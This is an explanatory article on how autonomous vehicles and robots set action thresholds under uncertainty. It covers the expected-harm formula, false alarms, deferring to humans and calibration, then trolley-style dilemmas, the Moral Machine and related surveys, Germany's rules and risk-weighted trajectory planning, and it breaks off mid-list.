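# Moral decisions and action thresholds in autonomous vehicles and robots

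## What a machine must settle before it acts

Autonomous vehicles, robots and some medical implants take physical actions based on sensor readings that may be wrong. A driverless car brakes because its software has classified a shape ahead as a pedestrian, and an implanted defibrillator shocks a heart because the rhythm looks lethal. Either machine can produce a false alarm, which means treating a hazard as real when it is not, or a miss, which means failing to respond to a real hazard. Designers cannot eliminate both errors, because harmless and dangerous situations sometimes produce the same readings, but they can choose the action threshold, the level of confidence at which the machine acts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

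Choosing that level is only partly an engineering problem, because the two errors often hurt different people, so whoever sets the threshold also decides who carries the risk. The calculation is short, and doctors and computer scientists used it long before driverless cars reached public roads.

### Detecting, advising and acting

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A parking sensor that beeps near a wall automates the first two stages. A dashboard light that signals the driver to brake also automates the third, and an automatic emergency brake automates all four.

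The step from the third stage to the fourth removes the driver's chance to dismiss a false alarm. A driver who gets a false warning can look up, see a plastic bag and carry on. The warning is irritating, and Jones noted in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that frequent unnecessary alerts make a collision warning less effective because drivers stop trusting it. When the car brakes by itself, a false alarm causes an actual stop on the road.

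The harm may also be irreversible, and it may hurt someone who never agreed to the machine's presence, such as the driver of the car behind. The machine has little time to decide, and *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) gives driving as the standard example of a moral decision with hardly any time for deliberation.

A machine does not always have a neutral option. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in the next second if it does nothing, and braking can also be dangerous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) works through an emergency-braking example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when no part of a vehicle has broken. The example lists unintended braking as a hazard because the car behind may run into the one that brakes.

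The same caution applies to a machine's fallback, which is what it does when it will not carry out its plan. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, simulated a robot that had to steer through a narrow passage and could wait safely when unsure. When they changed this fallback to driving straight on, collisions and total cost rose substantially.

### Deriving the threshold

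Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. A false alarm is acting when there is no hazard, and a miss is not acting when the hazard is real. Let F be how much worse a false alarm turns out than holding off would have, and let M be how much worse a miss turns out than acting would have. The expected harm of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm.

If the machine acts, it goes wrong only when there is no hazard, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If it holds off, it goes wrong only when the hazard is real, and the expected harm is p × M. Acting is better when

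p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (F + M) > F, and so the machine should act when

**p > F / (F + M).**

Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop for a pedestrian does 99. The car should then brake when the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds 1%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so values of 10 and 990 would give the same result.

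The formula appears in several fields with different notation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the medical version in *The threshold model revisited*, where a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Horvitz (1999) derived the formula in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for an email assistant that had to guess whether its user wanted to schedule a meeting. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed that it can be right to act on the less probable possibility, which people tend to find odd. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

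M covers only the harm that this action would have prevented. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for driverless cars. In trials with objects crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, about 1.1%, and failed to brake in 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. The designers expect the car's main driving system to deal first with anything that stays in view for several scans, so M for the backup brake is the harm that remains after the main system has had a chance to respond. The high miss rate therefore does not by itself show that the designers had little concern for collisions.

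The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. At 50% the two are equally bad, and at 90% a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. A team that sets a car to brake at 50% confidence because 50% sounds reasonable has weighted hitting a pedestrian the same as stopping needlessly, whether or not anyone on the team believes that.

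Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, extends this to machines whose threshold is set on a raw score that can't be read directly as a probability. The method uses the trade-off between the two errors at the chosen threshold. Suppose a slightly lower threshold would catch one more dangerous situation but cause 100 more false alarms. Designers who kept the original threshold were treating one miss as about as bad as 100 false alarms. Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated decision-makers and recovered the ratios built into them. The method assumes that the designers chose the threshold to minimise expected harm. If they chose it out of habit or to suit a weak sensor, the implied ratio still describes how the machine behaves, but it is not evidence of what the designers valued.

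### Why rare hazards make the rule uncomfortable

Most moments on a road or a factory floor are harmless, so even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 situation in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of real hazards (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless situations (its specificity). Over a million situations, it would catch about 99 of the 100 real hazards and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

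| | Hazard real | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| No alert | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of 1,099 alerts, 99 are right, or about 9%. If a needless stop is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 99, the threshold for braking is 1%, so the machine should still brake at every alert. Doing so gives a total loss of 1,099 units, 1,000 from needless stops and 99 from the one miss. Ignoring the alerts gives 100 misses and a total loss of 9,900 units.

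So under the better policy, ten out of eleven emergency stops are mistakes. Passengers will see the mistakes but will rarely be able to tell which stop saved someone. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about warnings. Collisions are so infrequent that only a small proportion of alarms will be true, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. Better sensors help, but even a tenfold cut in that rate, from raising specificity from 99.9% to 99.99%, would make only about half of the alerts correct.

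Small error rates are also misleading because a machine makes so many judgements. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a warning system that listens for hazards the car's cameras cannot see. Its designers set the threshold so that at most 1% of short listening windows in hazard-free recordings would trigger an alarm, yet it still produced 58 false alarms per hour of harmless driving. That figure is extrapolated from roughly six alarms in only about six minutes of hazard-free sound. Even as a rough estimate, it is far more than a driver would tolerate, and a car that braked that often would be undrivable.

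### Asking a person

An uncertain machine may be able to defer, which means handing the decision to a person, instead of acting or holding off. Let p be the probability that action is needed, M the loss from holding off when it is needed, and F the loss from acting when it isn't. Suppose, unrealistically, that the person is always right and that deferring always incurs a loss of A. Deferring is then better than holding off when A < p × M, or p > A/M, and better than acting when A < (1 − p) × F, or p < 1 − A/F. The machine should defer when p lies between those two limits.

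With F = 1, M = 99 and A = 0.1, the machine should ask when the probability of a hazard is between about 0.1% and 90%. This range replaces the single threshold at 1%. The 9% alert from the rare-hazard example falls well inside it, since the expected loss is 0.91 if the machine acts and 0.1 if it asks. The range narrows as A rises, and with these values of F and M it disappears once A reaches 0.99.

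Doctors have used a similar rule for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds on the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, whereas the simple version above assumes a perfect helper. Horvitz's email assistant could also do nothing, open a dialogue with the user, or go ahead, and some recent robots choose among similar options.

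On a road, a perfect helper is a strong assumption because a person takes time to answer. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a real hazard becomes unavoidable during the wait. That adds 0.1 × p × 99 to the expected loss from asking. At p = 9%, the total is about 0.99, which is more than the 0.91 expected from braking immediately, so the machine should no longer ask. Remote help suits a stopped car much better than one about to crash.

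### Calibration

All of this assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated detector reports a 1% chance of a pedestrian on a thousand occasions, a pedestrian is there on about ten of them.

Poor calibration can lead to the wrong decision even when the threshold is well chosen. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical screening example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the doctor should act when a patient's risk exceeds one third. One patient's true risk is 40%, but an overconfident model, one that pushes its estimates too far towards 0 or 100%, puts it at 22.9%. Because this is below the threshold, the doctor wrongly takes no action.

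Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found a similar failure in software that decides when to offer a computer user help. With uncalibrated probabilities, a plain 50% threshold caught 92% of the moments when help was wanted, and 28% of its offers were false alarms. A threshold calculated from the relative harm of missed moments and false alarms caught only 39%, and 40% of its offers were false alarms. The formula for the second threshold was correct, but it performed worse because the probabilities were wrong.

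A detector can also lose its calibration when it moves to a place where the hazard is more or less common. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the probability in such cases. For example, suppose a detector was trained on scenes, half of them dangerous, and reports 99% for some pattern of readings, which was accurate for those scenes. On a road where 1 situation in 10,000 is dangerous, the same readings mean a probability of just under 1%. With F = 1 and M = 99, the reported probability is far above the threshold for braking, but the corrected one is just below it.

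Some machines need only a weaker property, that their errors cluster among low-confidence cases. Gaus and colleagues studied this with software that recognises human activities and either acts on its guess or defers. On one dataset the software was wrong 36.5% of the time. When it acted only on the 10% of cases with the highest confidence, the error rate fell to 19.9%. Replacing one standard measure of confidence with another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of measure. But below a certain accuracy, which ranged from about 33% to 70% across their three datasets, confidence was a weak and unstable predictor of errors.

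### Waiting for a better look

A machine can often improve its estimate by taking another reading. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) give a rule for the same choice in medicine. A doctor should order another test only if the cost of the test plus the expected loss from acting after it is less than the expected loss from acting now. A test that could not change the treatment is therefore not worth ordering, however much it would improve the estimate. The best point to stop testing varied considerably across four sets of patient records. In some it was better to wait for the full information, and in others to act early.

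The car's version is harsher because the danger of waiting grows quickly. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops with 8 metres to spare. If it waits half a second for more camera frames, it stops with about 1 metre to spare. If it waits a full second, it hits the pedestrian at roughly 35 km/h. The Uber crash of 2018 involved a one-second pause.

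Jones describes the same trade-off for warnings. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was mistaken or the danger would have passed anyway. A designer can reduce false alarms by delaying the alert, but the delay makes some avoidable collisions unavoidable, which increases the number of misses.

### The dispute over what counts as a cost

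The formula uses given values for F and M and adds them as if they were the same kind of thing, but whether they are is a moral question. One side holds that only expected harm counts, which is a form of consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. On this view, a death caused by a needless stop counts the same as a death caused by a failure to stop, and the best threshold is the one that leaves the fewest people hurt. The view is attractive because anyone on the road might be the pedestrian or the driver behind, and a person who did not know which would want the total risk kept as low as possible.

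Others hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. People have a stronger claim not to be injured by others than to be rescued, which is why most of us think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. The formula can include this view as a weight on the harm that the machine's own intervention causes. If that harm counts ten times as much, F rises from 1 to 10 and the threshold rises from 1% to 10/109, or about 9.2%. The alert in the rare-hazard example is right 9.0% of the time, which is now just below the threshold, so the car drives on. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a similar weight to the medical formula for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than equal harms from disease. In their version, doubling the weight doubles the threshold.

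The philosopher James Rachels made the best-known attack on the distinction in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other intends to do the same, but finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches without helping. The second man seems no better than the first. Defenders reply that both men are so wicked that the difference between them is hard to see, and that it can be seen again in cases without malice, such as the surgeon's.

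Even people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm have to work out which error counts as doing harm, and the answer varies by machine. A heart implant that fires needlessly inflicts pain, whereas if it fails to fire, the patient's disease kills them, so the distinction favours holding back. But a car that fails to brake itself strikes the pedestrian, which is hard to describe as merely allowing a death. An engineer who raises a car's braking threshold on these grounds is therefore probably misapplying the distinction.

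A stricter position holds that some acts are barred however confident the machine is. In the formula, this amounts to an infinite F, which pushes the threshold to 100%. Kuipers notes that machines can apply firm rules quickly and people can understand them, but that in practice such rules always have exceptions and unintended consequences. No car can be sure that a manoeuvre will not kill a bystander, so a ban on any chance of doing so would rule out driving altogether. The natural repair is to allow the act when the chance is small enough, say under 1%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), argued that such limits fail when acts are combined, because each of two acts can pass the test while the pair fails it. A fleet of cars would face this problem every day. A hundred manoeuvres, each with a 0.9% chance of killing someone, would all be permitted,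 yet together they carry about a 60% chance of at least one death. A defender of the rule could apply the limit to the whole fleet instead, but engineers would then have to add up probabilities again.

Bontempi also questions whether a life and a few minutes' delay can be measured on a common scale. A machine with a threshold acts as if they can, so the threshold implies a ratio between them even if nobody states it. Kuipers proposes that rules and remembered cases guide the fast response, and that the machine calculate consequences afterwards, when there is time, to judge whether the response was right and to improve the next one. Someone must still choose the first set of rules, and the public may not want a machine to share human scruples about doing harm. Kuipers cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots for failing to make the choice with the best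 overall outcome in life-and-death dilemmas, but blamed humans for making it.

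## Whom to protect when a crash cannot be avoided

The life-and-death dilemmas in Malle's experiment derive from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in a 1967 essay on abortion. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the driver should turn. In a later version by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong, although one person still dies and five live. Philosophers use such pairs to work out which differences between cases matter morally.

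In 2014 Jason Millar applied the problem to a driverless car. The car is about to enter a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar asked whether the engineer, the passenger or the lawmaker should make this choice. The people who write a car's software can consider the choice long before any crash, whereas nobody expects a considered decision from a human driver with half a second to react.

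### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website to ask the public whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid a fatal crash. Between June 2016 and December 2017, they collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, one group would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable.

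Each session had 13 dilemmas. A program drew one entirely at random and built two around each of six attributes: gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. It also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, including babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. These variations gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

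The team used conjoint analysis, which infers how much each attribute matters from choices between combinations of attributes. To measure the effect of age, the researchers compared how often visitors spared young characters with how often they spared old ones. The program varied the other attributes at random, so their effects balanced out over millions of dilemmas. The difference between young and old was 49 percentage points. Since one group or the other had to die, visitors saved the young about three times out of four.

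Visitors' strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour pedestrians who were crossing legally and, less strongly, women, fit people and people of high status. They only weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. When the team ranked single characters, a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman ranked highest, and a criminal ranked below a dog.

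Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, among them Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some places that France has influenced.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Visitors from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. This is a problem for anyone who wants cars to follow local opinion, because cars in the most unequal countries would then do the most to protect the rich.

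With so many answers, random sampling error is negligible, but the visitors were self-selected. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the US population, almost all the preferences kept their direction and order. This is reassuring about the sample, but it doesn't show whether the questions were good.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

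Two years earlier, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, had asked more narrowly whether a car should kill its own passenger to save people outside. In the first of their six online surveys of US residents, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save just one pedestrian, as in Millar's tunnel.

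The same people were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of car on a 100-point scale. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimise casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in participants' own.

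Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by leaving cooperation to others. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. But participants' average support for a legal requirement stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save ten lives, and their median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a rule to 21 with it.

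A law meant to save lives could therefore increase deaths by keeping people in more dangerous cars. For example, if driverless cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and a self-sacrifice rule prevented five more, a one-year delay caused by the rule would take 200 years to make up. These figures are invented, and the survey respondents were judging a product that nobody could buy in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. Passengers in driverless taxis also don't choose the algorithm, so the reluctance to buy may matter less than it seemed to then.

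### Whether people want a machine to choose

Both surveys assumed that the car would decide. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), asked whether people wanted that. In their driving study, 242 people in the United States and Canada read that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program.

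Further studies found the same aversion to machines making parole, military and medical decisions, and it persisted when the outcomes were good. When a risky operation cured an injured child, participants rated the decision to operate at 3.43 if a doctor had made it and 2.71 if a computer had. They tended to see machines as having a limited ability to think and almost no ability to feel, which partly explained the gap.

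Participants were more comfortable with a machine that only gave advice. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer. Bigman and Gray treat this small study as inconclusive. However, Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), found across four studies with 2,604 people that participants distrusted utilitarian advisers, those ready to harm some people for the greater good of others.

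In one of Bigman and Gray's tests, more participants preferred a computer to a doctor when the computer had a better record. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants preferred the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% did. But the better record helped only when participants saw the two side by side. Those who rated a single decision-maker gave it no significant credit for the higher success rate. Similarly, a driverless car's good safety record may persuade people only if they see it next to the human record.

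### Offering equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that age or sex should not count. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

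The Moral Machine team replied to Bigman and Gray that the wording made the third option more attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third option referred to deciding "who to save and who to kill" without regard to personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%). But support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 61%, and 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

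The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most visitors did not choose the midpoint for species, number of lives, age or lawfulness. It was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The sliders started from an estimate based on each visitor's earlier answers, which may have pulled the results towards those answers. Still, the two camps agree more than their exchange suggests. They disagree mainly about age, and hardly anyone defends a car that weighs sex or wealth.

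A car that treats people equally by ignoring their personal features still needs a rule for deciding what to do, as Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two options. These rules can give very different results. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course treats them impartially but kills both. A better rule would first rule out staying on course, because it causes an unnecessary death, and then pick a side at random.

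Paulo and colleagues offered 102 people three impartial rules, each as an alternative to choosing a victim by age, gender or status. Participants took the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternation. The type of victim made a larger difference. People chose impartiality 90% of the time between a man and a woman and 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% between a child and an elderly person. The sample is small, but this last result suggests that people do not prefer to save children only because they are forced to choose.

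### Germany's rules

In 2017, before most countries had addressed the question, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

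The rules are consistent with earlier German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been treating innocent passengers as mere objects. A car that sacrifices one pedestrian to save three others raises a similar worry, but software that lowers everyone's risk in advance does not, since nobody yet knows who the victims would be.

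Germany's parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it must choose between human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | Commission's rules, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, 2021 |
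|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly favour people | People first | People first |
| More lives or fewer | Strongly favour more | General reduction of injuries may be justifiable; no offsetting of victims | No explicit rule |
| Young or old | Strongly favour the young | No distinction allowed | No distinction allowed |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Slightly favour pedestrians | No sacrifice of uninvolved people | No explicit rule |

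The clearest conflict is over children. Awad and colleagues warn that a government which gives children no priority will have to explain itself when a car kills a child to spare an adult, though they do not argue that governments must follow the survey. Defenders of the German rule can point to Bigman and Gray's results, at least on sex and status. They can also argue that a car that ignores age does not have to estimate it from a camera image at speed, so a wrong estimate cannot lead it to kill someone.

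The rule about uninvolved people is harder to apply. A person on the pavement plainly has no part in the risk, but the status of someone who steps into traffic against a red light is less clear. Awad and colleagues doubt that the rule would suit every country, because tolerance of jaywalking varies widely.

### Rare dilemmas and uncertain outcomes

Many critics think trolley-style dilemmas are irrelevant because real cars almost never have to choose between two certain deaths and can usually brake. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), which criticises the trolley framing, cites survey evidence that people would rather have the car stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that gives the best result.

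Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, because drivers who die cannot report one and survivors may not have noticed that they had a choice. They add that society needs an agreed answer no matter how rarely the dilemmas occur. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that with millions of cars on the road even unlikely events will happen, and that the software must do something when they do. They are right, but the rule "stay in lane and brake" already specifies an action for these cases, and the car can follow it without recognising a dilemma.

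The rarity of unavoidable crashes matters most when a car has to recognise one, as the threshold formula shows. Suppose a car can swerve into a wall, killing its one passenger, to save ten pedestrians. If it swerves unnecessarily, one person dies who would have lived, so F = 1. If it stays on course when the danger is real, ten people die instead of one, so M = 9. The car should swerve only if the probability that the ten will otherwise die exceeds F/(F + M) = 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. With a single pedestrian, as in Millar's tunnel, M is zero and the threshold is 100%. If only the number of deaths counts, the car should not swerve unless it is certain the pedestrian will otherwise die, and even then swerving would not reduce the number of deaths.

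The detector in the earlier rare-hazard example was right in only 9% of its alerts, which is below the 10% threshold, so a car relying on it should stay in its lane. True dilemmas must be far rarer than the hazard in that example, which was present in 1 situation in 10,000. If they occur once in 10 million situations, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Cars that swerved at every alert would kill about 10,000 passengers for every ten pedestrians they saved. The 76% who approved of sacrificing the passenger were not approving of that trade, because Bonnefon and colleagues had told them the outcome was certain.

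Awad and colleagues accept that certainty is unrealistic, but every character in their study was correctly identified and every death was certain, because adding doubt would have made the study unmanageable. Later work suggests that doubt changes people's answers. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports experiments that varied the risk to each side. People became more willing to save pedestrians as the danger to them rose. One expert interviewed about driverless cars for *‘That’s just weird’* (2025) thought that a perfect decision would need "the whole knowledge of the universe".

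Whom to protect is still a moral question when the outcome is uncertain. A car that moves away from a lorry and towards a cyclist shifts a small risk from one person to another, long before any crash. Awad and colleagues themselves describe such cases as more common than dilemmas.

### Why a majority is not a justification

Even perfect surveys would only measure what people prefer, and a preference can be wrong. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would have taken that as a reason to build it into cars. If so, majority support is not enough to justify favoring the young either. That policy needs an argument, perhaps that children have more years to lose or have had less of a life so far, and the argument would have to justify the policy whether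 or not most people agreed with it.

The preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions. People who had more time to think gave more utilitarian answers, and people who took the passenger's point of view tended to protect the passenger. Policymakers who relied on public opinion would have to choose which of these answers to count. Giving people time and asking them to consider the point of view of everyone on the road seems fairest, but that choice already involves a judgement about what makes an opinion worth following.

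Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat their data on public opinion as decisive. They argue that it is worth collecting because even the best rule is useless if it repels people so much that they avoid driverless cars. This is a good reason to find out what people think and to explain an unpopular rule carefully, but a much weaker reason to adopt the popular one.

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) turned Bonnefon and colleagues' cases into prompts in which the passenger is sometimes the respondent and sometimes a relative or coworker. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with the human answers from the Moral Machine and found that agreement rose with model size in a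 steady mathematical relationship. The study presents this as improved alignment with human preferences, but a model that matched those answers perfectly would favour the young over the old, which German law forbids driverless cars to do.

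## How a car divides risk in ordinary driving

On an ordinary trip, a driverless car's software continually adjusts the car's speed, position in the lane and distance from the vehicle ahead. Each adjustment changes somebody's chance of being hurt. Moving 20 cm to the left while overtaking a cyclist makes the cyclist safer but brings the passengers closer to oncoming traffic. Driving 5 km/h slower past parked cars protects anyone who steps out but delays the passengers and the drivers behind by a few seconds. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that cars distribute risk like this in regular traffic whether or not anyone designs them to, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question of how to distribute it.

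Human drivers make the same choices individually and by feel. Himmelreich (2018) points out in *Never Mind the Trolley* that when software drives, engineers have to spell out what "slow down" means at a crosswalk with a blocked view, and whatever they write becomes a policy for every car at every crosswalk. If a slightly faster approach adds a 1-in-100-million chance of injuring someone at each crossing, a person who drives across 20 crosswalks a day for 50 years has less than a 0.4% chance of causing an extra injury. A fleet that makes 10 million crossings a day would cause about 36 extra injuries a year.

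Himmelreich notes that studies of who yields to whom have found discrimination by age, race and income, so copying human drivers doesn't solve the problem. The law may add another bias, because American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost earnings, which gives manufacturers a reason to make cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent for choosing a car's position within its lane. Between a large truck and a small car, a vehicle that minimises total harm moves closer to the small car, because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though none of them agreed to this transfer of risk.

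Goodall still favours calculating risks, partly because investigators can read the numbers afterwards and dispute them. They might dispute numbers like those in a Google patent he discusses, in which a car waiting behind a truck could change lanes to see a traffic light that the truck is hiding. The patent assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian and 50 to interfering with a planned right turn. Goodall stresses that these are only examples, but a car that used them would accept up to a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid interfering with its turn.

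### A planner with explicit principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich, implemented this kind of weighing in working software. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2023.

The planner first generates many candidate paths that differ in speed and sideways position. A neural network predicts each nearby road user's most likely path, with a bell curve of possible positions around it. The planner uses these predictions and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability of a collision with each road user on each candidate path.

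It then estimates how badly each person would be hurt. The main input is the sudden change in velocity that a collision would cause. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed before the crash and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,600 kg car at 50 km/h hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash records converts Δv into a harm H between 0 and 1:

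H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

H is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury. The constants come from the crash data, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own curve because no vehicle surrounds them. The team deliberately left out age and gender.

Risk here means expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause (H). Both factors change along a path, so the planner uses the highest risk along it.

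Next, the planner rules out paths whose risk exceeds a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. This limit works like an action threshold, except that it applies to expected harm instead of confidence. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however slow the cyclist is. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time.

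Among the paths that pass, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, discomfort and slow progress. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each w is a weight and each J expresses an ethical principle:

- **J_B, total risk:** the average risk across all road users.
- **J_E, equality:** the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
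- **J_M, the worst-off:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. The team took this "maximin" idea from the philosopher John Rawls.
- **J_R, responsibility:** a deduction for road users who bear some responsibility for the danger.

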